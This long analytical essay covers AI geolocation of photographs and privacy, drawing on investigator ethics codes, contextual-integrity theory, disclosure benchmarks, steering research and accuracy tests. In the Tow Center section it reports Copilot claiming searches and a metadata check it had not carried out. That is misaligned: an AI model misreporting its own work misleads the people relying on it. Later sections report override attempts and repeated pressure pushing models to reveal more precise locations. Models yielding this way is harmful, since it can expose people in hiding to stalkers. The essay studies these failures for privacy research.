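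Since 2017, Europol, the EU's police agency, has published objects, such as a bag or a piece of clothing, cropped from the backgrounds of child-abuse images, and asked the public where the objects come from. Knowing the country helps, because it determines which police force can take up the case, but rescuing the child requires finding the exact home.

Trevor Rainbolt, a well-known GeoGuessr player, has located old family photographs for followers who did not know where they were taken. Many people would be content to know the town. PIGEON placed one tester's Yellowstone campsite to within about 35 miles, which would have been close enough for a caption in a photo album. But someone looking for the house where a grandmother grew up wants the address.

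Most of the exact places in this list are military bases, streets and crime scenes, where no private person lives. The clear exception is the home of an abused child, which is also the place it matters most to find. But the police who have to find it have specialist tools and legal powers that the public lacks. The grandmother's house is a harder case for a model that refuses such requests, because in a picture it may look exactly like a stranger's house.

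### The rules investigators have written for themselves

Open-source investigators know that their methods can hurt people, and they have written rules about it. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) produced the most thorough set after more than 150 consultations with experts. These rules treat geolocation as a normal part of verifying an image and cover it under general rules about personal information. Under their principle of data minimization, investigators should collect online material only if this is "justified for an articulable purpose", "necessary for achieving that purpose", and proportionate. They should apply these tests before they save anything.

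The same tests apply to material that anyone can see. OHCHR holds that public posts still have privacy implications, partly because of the "mosaic effect", in which separate pieces of harmless information identify someone when combined. A year of snapshots from one account can have this effect, even if no single picture reveals much.

OHCHR includes bystanders, and even alleged perpetrators, among the people an investigation should protect. Investigators have a duty of care to make sure that people who might be attacked "are not placed in greater danger" by the research. In their reports, they should consider "which material should be left out or redacted" to protect witnesses, victims and their communities. They should include personally identifiable information only if it serves a direct investigative purpose and the people concerned have consented, so an investigator who followed these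 rules could work out a witness's address but would not publish it without that purpose and consent.

In PITG's *The Need for an OSINT Protocol for Journalists* (2026), Gisela Pérez de Acha, an investigative reporter who has taught the subject at Berkeley, argues that the Berkeley rules suit prosecutors better than journalists. She rejects data minimization for reporters, who gather material based on its relevance to the story, and would restrict what they publish instead. One of her proposed rules is "We don't doxx people". She considers naming a military commander responsible for a documented atrocity to be accountability journalism, but considers it unethical to publish "a private individual's home address, phone number, or daily routine".

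Pérez de Acha also warns about the power investigators have over people who don't know anyone is looking at them. An investigator may have someone's location history and know their family situation before making contact, perhaps because that person once posted something in grief or anger. She says reporters should not take advantage of this, especially with victims. She considers existing ethics codes out of date, including that of the US Society of Professional Journalists. That code includes the principle that legal access to information doesn't by itself justify publishing it, but it offers little guidance on what to do with a photo showing the view from someone's balcony.

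CheckFirst's *Guidelines for Public Interest OSINT Investigations* (2023), by a working group of European practitioners, is closer to Berkeley's position. Under the guidelines, investigators should focus on "what should be done over what technically can be done", collect as little personal data as possible, and carry out a privacy review before publishing. The guidelines also distinguish the public interest from what the public is interested in.

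These rules can conflict with the custom of publishing enough evidence for any reader to check a location. A side-by-side comparison that lets readers confirm a house also shows them where it is. CheckFirst puts privacy first, and says that investigators who can't safely publish the supporting evidence should explain clearly how they reached their conclusion. This is a sensible compromise, but readers then have to trust the investigator, which the custom was meant to make unnecessary.

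Trace Labs, whose volunteers search for missing people, chooses cases in which the police have asked the public for help. It forbids volunteers to contact the missing person or the family, and it passes what they find to the police. These rules let strangers do the searching while limiting who learns the result. The limit matters because some missing people have run away from someone, and volunteers who gave an address to whoever asked for it might give it to that person.

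Hobbyists have simpler rules. Reddit hosts forums where people post a picture and ask others to identify the place, but it bans users from revealing other people's personal information anywhere on the site. Moderators and other members can cite this rule to object when somebody asks where a stranger lives. Everyone in the forum can also see the request, which probably deters some people from making it.

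### Checking, and the Tow Center's test

All of these codes assume that investigators will check what they find. Pérez de Acha wants reporters to treat an open-source finding "as a lead, not a conclusion". For the execution site that Bellingcat located, this would mean having a witness or a physical analysis confirm that the stains were blood. She also distinguishes fact-checking, which requires corroboration from other kinds of evidence, from verifying when and where a picture was taken.

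*Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025) describes a test of chatbots by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. The researchers gave seven chatbots, counting two versions of ChatGPT separately, ten news photographs by professional photojournalists. They asked whether each picture was real and for its location, date and source. A human checker could have found the answers fairly quickly by following the links from a reverse image search. Only 14 of 280 queries produced the correct location, date and photographer. The best model, GPT-5, did so just over a quarter of the time.

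A trained checker would catch some of the mistakes at once. Perplexity correctly identified a photograph of the October 2024 floods in Valencia from the car number plates, the buildings and the muddy water. Grok identified many of the same clues but placed the floods in Venice because somebody's T-shirt read "Venice Beach". Copilot's report on a picture of the Myanmar earthquake listed searches and a metadata check that it had not carried out, then attributed the picture to a John Smith at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow. Every model also labelled at least one genuine photograph as AI-generated.

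The models were better at geolocation than the figure of 14 in 280 suggests. The researchers required the correct location, date and photographer, and the models did best on the location and worst on the photographer. A stalker doesn't need the date or the photographer's name. The models are also from the summer of 2025, and newer ones locate photographs considerably better. The test is better evidence that chatbots were bad at judging their own answers. With the slower research modes turned on, they gave more answers, but not necessarily more correct ones. After Bellingcat's 2025 tests, GIJN similarly warned users not to rely solely on a model's answer.

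Foeke Postma, who ran the Bellingcat tests, told the Columbia Journalism Review that he uses models as "a very specific tool" for details he might not immediately notice. Mike Caulfield, who researches online information, thought their real value was in providing clues that one could verify. He warned that people without expertise can't tell a good answer from one where the model is "just making stuff up". This makes general availability less beneficial than it first appears. The people who gain most from the models are trained checkers, who already have norms. A member of the public who asks whether a war photograph is real may come away more confused.

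A stalker can often check a model's answer more easily than a journalist can. He may know which city his former partner moved to, and he can visit the street. If the answer is wrong, he may lose only an afternoon, but a newsroom that publishes a wrong location misleads its readers and damages its reputation.

### People who never learned the norms

Norms influence members of a community. Beginners used to learn geolocation from guides, courses and forums run by people who cared how others used it, and they usually picked up some of the ethics too. This wasn't guaranteed, because anyone could read the guides alone. Pérez de Acha acknowledges that people can use the same methods to stalk and harass. But learning took time, and beginners who wanted help had to ask others for it.

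Early chatbots still required their users to have some skill at geolocation. In Bellingcat's *Can AI Chatbots Be Used for Geolocation*, a 2023 test, Dennis Kovtun gave Bing's chatbot a picture of the city hall in Edmonton, Canada, a very recognizable landmark, and told it the city. The chatbot named a bridge, and identified the building only after Kovtun pointed out the pyramid-shaped roof and the public square. Users at the time had to know which details mattered, but current models usually don't need such help.

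GeoSpy had an audience of investigators with their own norms, but those norms did not keep other users away. Its developer, Dan Heinen, announced it on Reddit as a side project built with his brothers, and it quickly attracted interest from open-source investigators. According to The Digital Speaker's *GeoSpy*, logs from the tool's chat server showed both legitimate uses and questionable requests, and the company restricted access to law enforcement and businesses because of ethical concerns. This is a second-hand account of one small company, so it can't show how common the questionable requests were.

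The norms also cover doxing better than stalking. Pérez de Acha's rule and Reddit's both forbid publishing a home address, which is what a doxer does. A stalker wants the address for himself, and the harm begins when he gets it. Only rules about searching, such as OHCHR's test of necessity, would apply to him, and Pérez de Acha thinks those rules are unsuitable for journalists. Judges at the International Criminal Court can exclude evidence that investigators obtained by violating someone's privacy, and an editor can fire a reporter, but these sanctions have little effect on a stalker because he has no case to bring and no editor.

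Supporters of availability can reply that the law and platform rules apply even to people who have never heard of the Berkeley Protocol. Many countries make stalking a crime. Developers can close accounts, and some monitor for abuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company disrupted malicious operations in seven areas, including surveillance, between December 2025 and August 2026, and shared intelligence with the authorities where appropriate. Searching through a chatbot account also leaves a record that police can demand, unlike searching with a paper map. Knowing this may deter some people from looking for an address.

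This reply works better against organised abuse than against a single stalker. A company can detect the pattern when an operation tracks hundreds of people, but a man asking about one photograph looks like any other user. If the company closes his account a week later, he still knows the street. Stalking laws generally require repeated conduct, so the police may have nothing to act on until he has turned up more than once. Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, binds newsrooms and research groups but exempts purely personal activity, which may cover much of what he does before he contacts anyone.

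Platform rules also don't constrain people who run a model on their own hardware. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that people can download and run themselves, located 16.7% of Anthropic's Flickr photographs to within a kilometre. Someone who runs it this way has no account to close, and only the law still applies to them. Supporters of leaving the ability available can fairly point out that a refusal by ChatGPT or Claude wouldn't stop this person either.

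Investigators' norms are a good reason to trust trained investigators with the ability, but a much weaker reason to give it to everyone. One response would be to limit access to approved users, as GeoSpy did, and to include newsrooms and human-rights groups as well as the police. Large organisations could probably get approved. It would be harder for freelancers, students, people living in the places they document, and amateurs such as Higgins, who had no newsroom's support when he compared the tank video with satellite images of Tiji.

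## The case for limiting the answer according to what the photograph shows

A developer could let anyone ask and vary the precision of the answer according to what the photograph shows, instead of approving users. The model would give the exact location of a landmark, give only the city for a portrait of someone on an ordinary street, and decline to locate the inside of a home. Nobody would have to prove they were a journalist, so amateurs and freelancers could still use the model.

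Yang, Mendes and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for this position in *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?* They argue that blanket restrictions treat legitimate and malicious uses alike. Someone who posts a picture of the replica Eiffel Tower in Las Vegas presumably wants people to know where it is, so a refusal protects nobody. Limiting answers by what the photo shows looks like a good compromise, because those who want refusals worry mainly about private people and their homes, while investigators mostly need to locate bases, streets and crime scenes. It works only if the photo contains enough information to decide how much to disclose, and if models act on that information.

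### Privacy as information going where people expect

The theory behind this position is contextual integrity, which Helen Nissenbaum set out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). Nissenbaum thought that existing theories of privacy dealt badly with surveillance in public, where anyone is free to look. Photographs on an open account raise the same difficulty, because a theory that limits privacy to secrets would not protect them.

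Contextual integrity defines privacy as information flowing the way people expect in a given setting. Many patients would not mind if their doctor shared their records with another doctor, but they would mind if the doctor sold them to a marketing company (Bit by Bit, *6.6.3 Privacy*). The theory also applies to how precise a location is. An airline has to know a passenger's destination city, but asking where the passenger will be staying would be inappropriate, according to *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005).

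Nissenbaum, in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes a flow of information by five parameters: the subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which it passes (the "transmission principle"). Suppose a woman posts a picture of herself on her balcony. She is both subject and sender, her followers are the recipients, and the information is how she looks that day. Now suppose a stranger gives the picture to a model and gets back the name of her street. The recipient, the type of information and the terms have all changed, so she has a complaint even though the picture was public.

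This theory avoids a problem with the argument from consent, which seemed to forbid people from recognising a beach in a friend's photograph. Friends have always done that, and nobody who posts a beach picture expects otherwise. The theory gives less guidance where expectations have not formed yet. Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider, in *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, recommend describing the flow of information and comparing it with the norms of its setting. But most people have never considered whether a machine should be allowed to work out their street from a picture of their balcony, so somebody has to decide on a norm before anyone can test a model against it.

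### GPTGeoChat and limits that the owner sets

An early test let the owner of a photograph decide how precisely a model could locate it. Mendes, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Granular Privacy Control for Geolocation with Vision Language Models*, reasoned that a travel influencer may want followers to find the exact spot, while a private person photographed near home may accept revealing only the city or country. They built GPTGeoChat, a set of 1,000 conversations in which paid annotators questioned GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, about where stock photographs had been taken. After each reply, the annotators recorded how much the conversation had revealed so far: the country, city, neighbourhood, name of the place or coordinates.

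A second model then acted as moderator. It received the picture, the conversation and a limit that the owner or an administrator might have set, such as "country only", and had to block any reply that exceeded it. Mendes and colleagues scored the moderators from 0 to 1, deducting for both missing a revealing reply and blocking a harmless one. GPT-4V, working from written instructions, scored about 0.8 for countries, cities and neighbourhoods, as did much smaller models that the researchers had fine-tuned (trained further on example conversations). The fine-tuned models were 10 to 15% better at catching the names of particular restaurants and buildings. Some small models that had only instructions did little better than chance.

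Even good moderators let a little location information through. Mendes and colleagues gave the place information left in the moderated conversations to a geocoding service, which turns place names into coordinates. With the best moderator set to reveal only the country, this still located 3% of the pictures to within 20 km. The researchers thought that might be too many for a social network trying to stop automated attacks on its users.

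The larger problem is that the owner has to be there to set the limit. A stranger who saves a picture from someone's account and uploads it to a chatbot will not pass on the owner's wishes. Several of the same researchers therefore then studied whether a model could infer the right limit from the picture alone.

### VLM-GeoPrivacy and who decides what is too much

Yang and colleagues built a benchmark called VLM-GeoPrivacy to test this. They started with more than 100,000 pictures from existing collections and kept 1,200 that contained something sensitive, such as people, a protest or a car's number plate. Annotators answered seven questions about each picture. Six were about the context, including how recognisable the place was, whether the photographer had meant to show it, whether any faces were visible, and whether the photographer had probably overlooked a clue. The last was how precisely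 a model should give the location: no more than the continent, the country or city, or the exact place. The annotators wanted the location withheld for about 40% of the pictures, limited to the country or city for 20%, and given exactly for 40%.

The annotators followed detailed rules that the researchers wrote, drawing on European data protection law, an international human rights treaty and American law on children's privacy. By default, a model should decline if a picture shows a home, a child, a religious gathering, a politically sensitive event or unlawful behaviour. Under another rule, a place counted as globally recognisable only if it had more than 50,000 reviews on Google Maps. When two annotators labelled the same 200 pictures after training, their agreement on the disclosure level was 0.83, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

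That is good agreement, but it shows only that trained people can apply these rules consistently. The people in the photographs might have chosen differently, and so might the public. Yang and colleagues say they aimed for average expectations and do not claim to capture all the reasons people share pictures.

Investigators would certainly dispute some of the rules, because a model that followed them would fail investigators in some of the cases where their work matters most. In one of the benchmark's illustrations, a model discloses too much by naming the Ukrainian parliament as the site of a protest. Yang and colleagues want to protect the protesters' identities, but a reporter checking a video of the protest needs the location, and the police probably know it already. Under the default for unlawful behaviour, a model would also withhold the location of an execution video like the one Bellingcat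 investigated.

The benchmark also contains very little evidence about homes. A model sorted the pictures and put only 0.2% of them, two or three in all, under private indoor spaces and 2.3% under private outdoor spaces. Because each picture got only one category, a few of the portraits may also show private interiors. Still, the results mostly concern people in public places.

Yang and colleagues asked 14 models from 2025 or earlier where a picture was taken, and told them to give whatever level of detail they thought appropriate. This is an easier test than everyday use, in which nobody reminds the model to be discreet. Even so, the best model, o3, matched the annotators only 49.7% of the time. A program that declined every request would have matched them about 40% of the time.

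OpenAI's GPT-5 disclosed too much for 47.6% of the pictures and too little for 7.1%, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 disclosed too much for 11.5% and too little for 39.2%. When the annotators wanted no location at all, GPT-5 still gave the country or something more precise 83.5% of the time, and Claude did so 20.4% of the time. These figures measure only how specific the answers were, so even a wrong street address counts as disclosing too much.

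Models were somewhat more careful when a face was visible, but much less so than the annotators. They also tended to be too vague about pictures without visible faces, where precision would have done little harm. Some of their caution may have come from not knowing the location. GPT-4.1-mini was less likely than the larger GPT-4.1 to disclose too much, and Yang and colleagues suggest that smaller models abstain more because they are less sure of the place. That kind of caution will disappear as models get better at geolocation.

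When the researchers pressed o3 for more detail over several turns, the share of pictures for which it disclosed too much rose from 38.9% to 60.4%. A blatant attempt to override its rules reduced the share to 10.6%, so an ordinary user who kept asking o3 would have learned more than an obvious attacker. But the same attack raised GPT-5's share to 61.1%.

GPT-5 picked the right level 64.7% of the time when it was given the rules and a list of options, compared with 45.3% when it answered freely. Showing it three labelled examples of similar pictures cut its rate of disclosing too much by 24.9%. Apparently, it could judge some pictures correctly but didn't use that judgement in its answers.

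### Reading the right level from inside the model

In *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) looked for that gap inside four small open-weight models. After such a model processes a picture and a question, but before it writes its first word, it holds a long list of numbers called a hidden state. The researchers used the VLM-GeoPrivacy labels to fit a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts one of the three disclosure levels from a weighted sum of these numbers.

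On pictures held back for testing, the four models' own answers were at the right level 28% to 47% of the time. The probe recovered the right level 54% to 59% of the time.

The result probably shows that the hidden state contains the features on which the annotators' rules depend, such as faces and landmarks, in a form that a simple formula can use. It doesn't establish that the models had computed the right level and failed to use it, because only the probe had been trained on hundreds of labelled pictures to match the annotators' choices.

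Chen and colleagues then checked whether the three levels lie in order. They averaged the hidden states for each level and compared the step from "decline" to "city" with the step from "city" to "exact". The two steps pointed in broadly similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.55 to 0.93 at the best layer of each model (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). A single scale can therefore roughly represent how much a model should disclose.

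Their method uses that scale to choose a level and then pushes the model towards it. To choose the level, a component called a router computes

u = (h − m) · a,

where h is the hidden state for the new picture and question, m is the average hidden state over the example pictures, and a is the shared direction of the two steps, reversed so that it points from "exact" towards "decline". A high u means that the model should decline, a low u means that it may name the exact place, and a value in between means that it should stop at the country or city. The researchers set the two cut-offs using labelled examples.

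To control how much the model discloses, the researchers first let it answer normally and sorted its answers by how much they disclosed. Subtracting the average hidden state of the city-level answers from that of the refusals gives a vector that leads the model to disclose less. Subtracting it from the average for the exact answers gives a vector that leads the model to disclose more. At every word the model writes, the program adds a multiple of one of these vectors to the hidden state, depending on the level the router has chosen, and adds nothing if that is the city level. The model's weights don't change.

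For comparison, Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on 605 example answers at the right level. The table gives the share of answers at the right level and how often each model gave at least a country when it should have declined.

| Model | Right level: unmodified | Right level: steered | Right level: fine-tuned | Failed to decline: unmodified | Failed to decline: steered | Failed to decline: fine-tuned |
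|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 39.9% | 54.1% | 51.4% | 54.1% | 33.0% | 43.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 47.3% | 58.5% | 64.2% | 82.7% | 54.2% | 29.6% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 38.7% | 54.3% | 60.5% | 83.7% | 53.1% | 26.5% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 33.0% | 54.1% | 48.6% | 61.7% | 33.7% | 64.3% |

(InstructBLIP's unmodified score was 28.0% in the comparison with the probe, probably because the table leaves out answers that fitted none of the three levels.)

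Steering helped all four models, and on three of them it reduced both kinds of error. A written privacy policy mostly made the models vaguer in all their answers. Fine-tuning did clearly better than steering on Qwen3.5-4B and Llama, where it lowered scores on three tests of general ability by at most about four percentage points. But on one of those tests, fine-tuning lowered the score of InstructBLIP, an older model, from 76% to 44%, while steering left it at 75%. A company training a current model would probably choose fine-tuning on this evidence.

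The router may be the more useful half of the method. On Qwen3.5-4B, the newest of the four models, telling the model in words which level the router had chosen produced the right level 65.4% of the time, better than steering and slightly better than fine-tuning. But even when the annotators' own choice replaced the router's, the steered models disclosed the right amount only 65 to 74% of the time.

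Steering could also make excessive disclosure more common. When the researchers repeatedly asked Qwen2.5-VL-3B for more detail, the steered version disclosed too much for 56% of pictures, compared with 31% for the unmodified version. Refitting the router on such requests lowered the figure to 33%, but refitting helps only with kinds of pressure the developer has anticipated.

Chen and colleagues also tried the method on Luo and colleagues' photographs, which include many more private spaces, after refitting it to those pictures. The best steered model gave the right level 44% of the time, up from 21%. But declining was the right response to 65 of the 101 test pictures, so a program that always declined would have scored 64%. The steered models still gave at least the country for 46% to 75% of the pictures they should have declined. For photographs like these, always declining would have protected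 people better than any of the steered models did.

### What the photograph does not show

Models will probably get better at matching the annotators, since fine-tuning on a few hundred examples already helps. But even a model that matched them perfectly could not tell from the picture who is asking. A man who has lost touch with his sister might upload her latest profile picture and ask where she is, and so might the violent husband she left.

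This difference is crucial by the theory's own standards. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) explains that changing any one of Nissenbaum's five parameters can change what people expect, and that neither a human nor a computer can judge a flow without knowing its context. In a study by Nissenbaum and the business ethicist Kirsten Martin, described in Mendoza College of Business' *Consumer views on third-party uses of personal location data vary, study shows*, people's views of location tracking also depended on what the data was for. VLM-GeoPrivacy fixes the recipient as whoever is using the model, "who could be malicious", and leaves out the purpose. It therefore tests whether models detect sensitive things in a picture, which is only part of contextual integrity.

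Yang and colleagues reply that models really are in this situation. The person who posted the picture is absent, and the person asking may lie, so the model should give an answer that would be appropriate for anyone. The brother and the husband would get the same limited answer. The brother would get less help, but he could still go to the police, who can look for her without telling him where she is.

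Limiting the answer this way works well when the picture looks sensitive. It would have covered the selfie that led a stalker to Ena Matsuoka, which showed her face and contained a clue she had surely overlooked. It works much less well when the picture looks harmless. The benchmark's rules treat pictures of scenery as generally safer to locate than pictures of people. But the view from a refuge window may contain only roofs and hills, and Kelsey Piper's beach photo showed only sand, waves and sky. A model following these rules might locate both exactly, although either location could tell a stalker where to go.

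Asking users why they want to know where a photo was taken probably wouldn't distinguish honest people from the husband, who could also give a reason, describe his wife accurately and produce family photographs. *GeoContext* found that models tend to confirm false claims about where a picture was taken, so they are unlikely to be good at detecting a false claim about a relationship.

Another option is to use models where more of the context is available. Mendes and colleagues point out that Meta built its AI assistant into the Facebook feed in 2024. A social network has data on who posted a picture, who is asking about it and whether one has blocked the other, and it could apply a limit that the picture's owner had chosen. A general chatbot lacks this information about the sender and the recipient. The limit stops working once someone takes a screenshot and uploads it elsewhere.

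City-level answers also pose a problem, because the benchmark's middle level covers anything between 1 and 200 km. It treats a city of ten million and a village of three hundred alike, although naming the village may leave only a few streets to search. Such vagueness is a common weakness in privacy rules. Martin and Nissenbaum (2020) observe in *What Is It About Location?* that companies seeking location data exploit ambiguity about what "location" means to get around strict limits. A developer could protect people in small places by requiring any area the model names to have a minimum population.

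A population threshold would not help everyone. For most people, the name of a large city reveals little that their friends and colleagues don't already know, but for a woman in hiding, it may narrow her pursuer's search from a whole country to one city. A model could give only the country, as Chen and colleagues' fine-tuning examples did at this level, but even that would reveal too much if she had fled abroad. Naming the country would still be enough to disprove some false claims about war footage, though not to tell a family which town their grandmother's photograph came from.

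No level of location detail is safe for everyone, and a photo seldom shows who needs more protection. Defenders of limiting the answer by what the photo shows can accept this and argue that a rule that protects most people is still worth having. They could also have models decline whenever a private person is recognisable. This would protect more people in hiding, but models could no longer name the city in street portraits. It would also miss a photo of the view from the window of someone in hiding, because no one appears in it.

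## How accurately models locate ordinary photographs

A model that refuses to locate a photograph, or answers vaguely, protects someone only if its full answer would have come close to them. In one academic test, a model placed 61% of the pictures within a kilometre of the correct location, while in another, a model placed fewer than 1% that closely. Much of that gap comes from the researchers' choice of pictures.

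### Which distance matters

California's threshold for precise location is a radius of 564 metres, an area of about one square kilometre, but few researchers test models at this distance. Most report accuracy within the distances that Haas and colleagues used for PIGEON: 1 km (street), 25 km (city), 200 km (region), 750 km (country) and 2,500 km (continent).

"Street level" is a generous name for the smallest band. A 1 km radius covers 3.1 square kilometres, which usually means a lot of streets. A 25 km radius covers about 1,960 square kilometres, enough for a large city and the towns around it. The number of homes inside a circle is roughly

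N = πr²ρ,

where r is the radius in kilometres and ρ is the number of homes per square kilometre. Suppose, for illustration, that a town has 500 homes per square kilometre. An answer known to be good to 1 km leaves about 1,570 homes, and one good to 100 metres leaves about 16. At 10 metres only one house, or perhaps two, would remain. In countryside with 10 homes per square kilometre, the 1 km circle holds only about 30.

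A guess within 100 metres is nearly enough to find a home, because someone with the photograph can compare it with 16 houses in a few minutes. A guess within a kilometre is nearly enough only where few people live, and one within 25 km usually reveals only the city.

### How the tests keep score

The simplest measure of accuracy is the median error, the distance from the true location within which half of the guesses fall. It describes a typical guess, but not how often a model gets very close. The within-distance rate measures how often directly, as the share of photographs placed within a stated distance of the true location.

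Many tests also use the GeoGuessr score. A guess that is d kilometres off earns

S = 5000 · exp(−d/1492.7).

On a 5,000-point scale, a guess 2,000 km away scores about 1,310 and one 200 km away about 4,370, so the score clearly distinguishes a guess on the right continent from one in the right region. It barely distinguishes a guess 5 km away (4,983) from one 500 metres away (4,998), although the closer guess leaves a hundredth of the area to search.

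Postma and Ramalho (2026) ran into this problem in Bellingcat's latest test, reported in *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, and added a second measure, a logarithmic score from 0 to 100. Cutting the error from 5 km to 500 metres raises the score as much as cutting it from 500 km to 50 km.

Median error can also hide how often a model locates photographs precisely. Haas and colleagues tested the single-photograph version of PIGEON on several collections. Its median error was similar on a set of Flickr pictures (383 km) and a set of Street View scenes (415 km). But it placed 10.4% of the Flickr pictures within a kilometre, the distance that matters most for privacy, compared with only 0.7% of the Street View scenes.

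### Anthropic's 6,000 photographs

In Anthropic's September 2026 test, the models had to locate 6,000 photographs from Flickr without tools or metadata. The company chose pictures with precise geotags, removed those that nobody could locate, such as drawings and extreme close-ups, and balanced the rest by continent.

| Model | Median error | Within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 km | 23.7% |
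| Mythos 5 | 47 km | 23.1% |
| Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 385 km | 16.7% |

The bottom two rows also show why median error alone can mislead. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, and Sonnet 5 were level on median error, but Kimi placed about 1.7 times as many photographs within a kilometre. It placed nearly as many within that distance as Opus 5, although its median error was twice as large.

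Even the best model missed by more than a kilometre on three out of four photographs. Models usually give an answer whether or not they are close, so a person who submits a single picture does not know if the answer is within a kilometre. But these models worked from one picture without help. Someone with several pictures of the same neighbourhood gets several tries, and consumer products come with web search.

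The selection of photographs also affects the figures. The 23.7% applies to pictures that contain some clue to their location. Removing the rest is sensible for comparing models, but a real account has many pictures without such clues, such as close-ups of food or pets indoors. People also tend to post pictures on Flickr because the place was worth photographing, which is seldom true of their own home.

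### Whether this is "approaching superhuman"

Anthropic concluded from these results that the best models are "approaching superhuman" at locating outdoor photos. But it had no human results for its own photographs, so it used figures that Haas and colleagues had collected from 458 GeoGuessr matches. The median error in those matches was 151 km for players in the Champion Division (the top 0.01%), 174 km for the Master Division and 1,714 km for the Gold Division. Mythos Preview's error of 37 km is lower than all three, and Opus 5's is about the same as the Master Division's.

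Anthropic acknowledges that the players had a different task, and the differences don't all favour the same side. The models were at a disadvantage in having only one still frame, while the players could turn around and move along the road. When Haas and colleagues gave an early version of PIGEON four pictures covering a 360-degree view instead of a single picture, its median error fell from 131 km to 61 km.

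But GeoGuessr makes its rounds harder as a match goes on, which inflates the players' errors. PIGEON itself did worse in those matches than on an ordinary sample of Street View scenes, where its median error was 44 km. The players also had to locate stretches of road, many with little in view, while the models were tested on pictures of places that somebody had wanted to photograph.

*Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on 4,536 Flickr pictures and on 5,000 pictures from Mapillary, a site where users share street-level images. Gemini placed 55% of the Flickr pictures within 200 km, but only 37% of the street pictures. Its median error on the street pictures was therefore more than 200 km, worse than the Champion players' 151 km. Whether the same model looks better or worse than the best players depends on the kind of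 picture.

At the start of 2026, experts were still slightly ahead of models when both looked at the same scenes. Talreja and colleagues report that their three GeoGuessr experts named the right country for 90%, 97% and 97% of scenes, while the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, managed 91%. The experts' percentages appear to come from the 150 scenes that all three played and the models' from all 500, so small gaps mean little. The experts also sometimes used the game's compass, which the models did not have, and they know the quirks of Google's cameras. Newer models may well have closed the gap.

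The people in this comparison are also playing a game from memory, while an investigator can use maps, satellite images and reverse image search, and can spend days on one picture. Nobody has shown that a model beats a patient investigator at finding the exact spot. The best models do now seem to identify the region where an outdoor snapshot was taken about as well as the best players, and much faster.

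### Photographs that were never online

Models may have seen Flickr pictures in training, which makes those pictures a flawed test. Postma and Ramalho avoided this problem by using 52 photographs that had never appeared on the internet. In October 2026 they tested models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, and two specialised geolocation systems. They chose harder pictures than those in Bellingcat's two rounds of 2025 and accepted only one set of coordinates per picture.

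Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. Several models placed at least 10 of the 52 photographs within a kilometre, and the top ones placed more than half within 25 km. One specialised service declined four pictures and Mistral's model declined one, too few to affect the results much.

Ten out of 52 is 19%, which is close to Anthropic's figures for its stronger models. With so few pictures, however, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 32%. And because Bellingcat picked difficult photographs while Anthropic removed impossible ones, similar rates do not mean that the two tests were equally hard. The result is still useful because the models cannot have memorised these pictures. Postma and Ramalho concluded that models have improved markedly at finding the general area, but that none was close to reliably finding the exact spot.

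The Paper, a Chinese news site, ran a smaller test in November 2026 on products that most people could use. 网易 (NetEase) republished its article, *明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类？* ("Has AI overtaken humans at geolocation?", 2026). The fact-checkers took ten photographs from colleagues' phones, each taken in a different country, including Sweden, Kenya, Chile and Thailand. They removed the coordinates and gave the pictures to the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, the Chinese chatbots Doubao and DeepSeek, and two specialised tools, GeoSeer and Geo-Sleuth.

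ChatGPT had a median error of 0.39 km, and Geo-Sleuth, which was running an OpenAI model, had one of 0.63 km. Each placed six of the ten pictures within a kilometre. Gemini's median error was 259 km and DeepSeek's was 420 km, although each placed five pictures within 25 km.

Those medians look so far apart mostly because there were only ten pictures. With ten guesses, the median is halfway between the fifth best and the sixth best. DeepSeek's sixth-best guess must have been hundreds of kilometres off, while ChatGPT's was off by less than a kilometre. Different results on a couple of pictures could have swapped the two medians. The paper notes that it ran each picture only once and that the results may be partly random.

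The GeoGuessr score doesn't show how often a model locates a picture precisely. In this test, GeoSeer had the highest total score and Doubao the second highest, ahead of ChatGPT and Geo-Sleuth, because they made fewer very large errors, but they placed far fewer pictures within a kilometre. A traveller captioning holiday pictures might prefer GeoSeer, while someone trying to find a particular building would do better with ChatGPT, even though it sometimes gets the country wrong.

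### Why holiday snaps are easier than ordinary streets

The 61% figure comes from Grainge and colleagues, whose best model did well on pictures resembling social media posts and badly on street scenes. They attribute the gap to distinctive details and writing in the social media-style pictures. They suspect it comes from the models' training data rather than their design. If so, the gap could narrow as companies train on more varied pictures.

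Refusals also distort some of these figures. Grainge and colleagues counted missing answers as wrong, and o3 failed to give usable coordinates for about a third of the pictures across the four collections. It still named the right city more often than any other model. It placed 37% of the social-media-like pictures within a kilometre of the correct location, which probably understates what it could do.

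In Jiang and colleagues' results, models from late 2026 also located snapshots better than street pictures. Gemini 3.8 Flash placed 24.3% of the Flickr pictures within a kilometre, and GPT-6.1 Sol placed 17.2%. On the Mapillary street pictures, the figures were 7.0% and 6.1%. Even these are too high, because 274 of the 5,000 street pictures had GPS coordinates printed on them, which some dashboard cameras add. If the two models read the coordinates on all 274, they placed only about 1.6% and 0.6% of the remaining street pictures within a kilometre.

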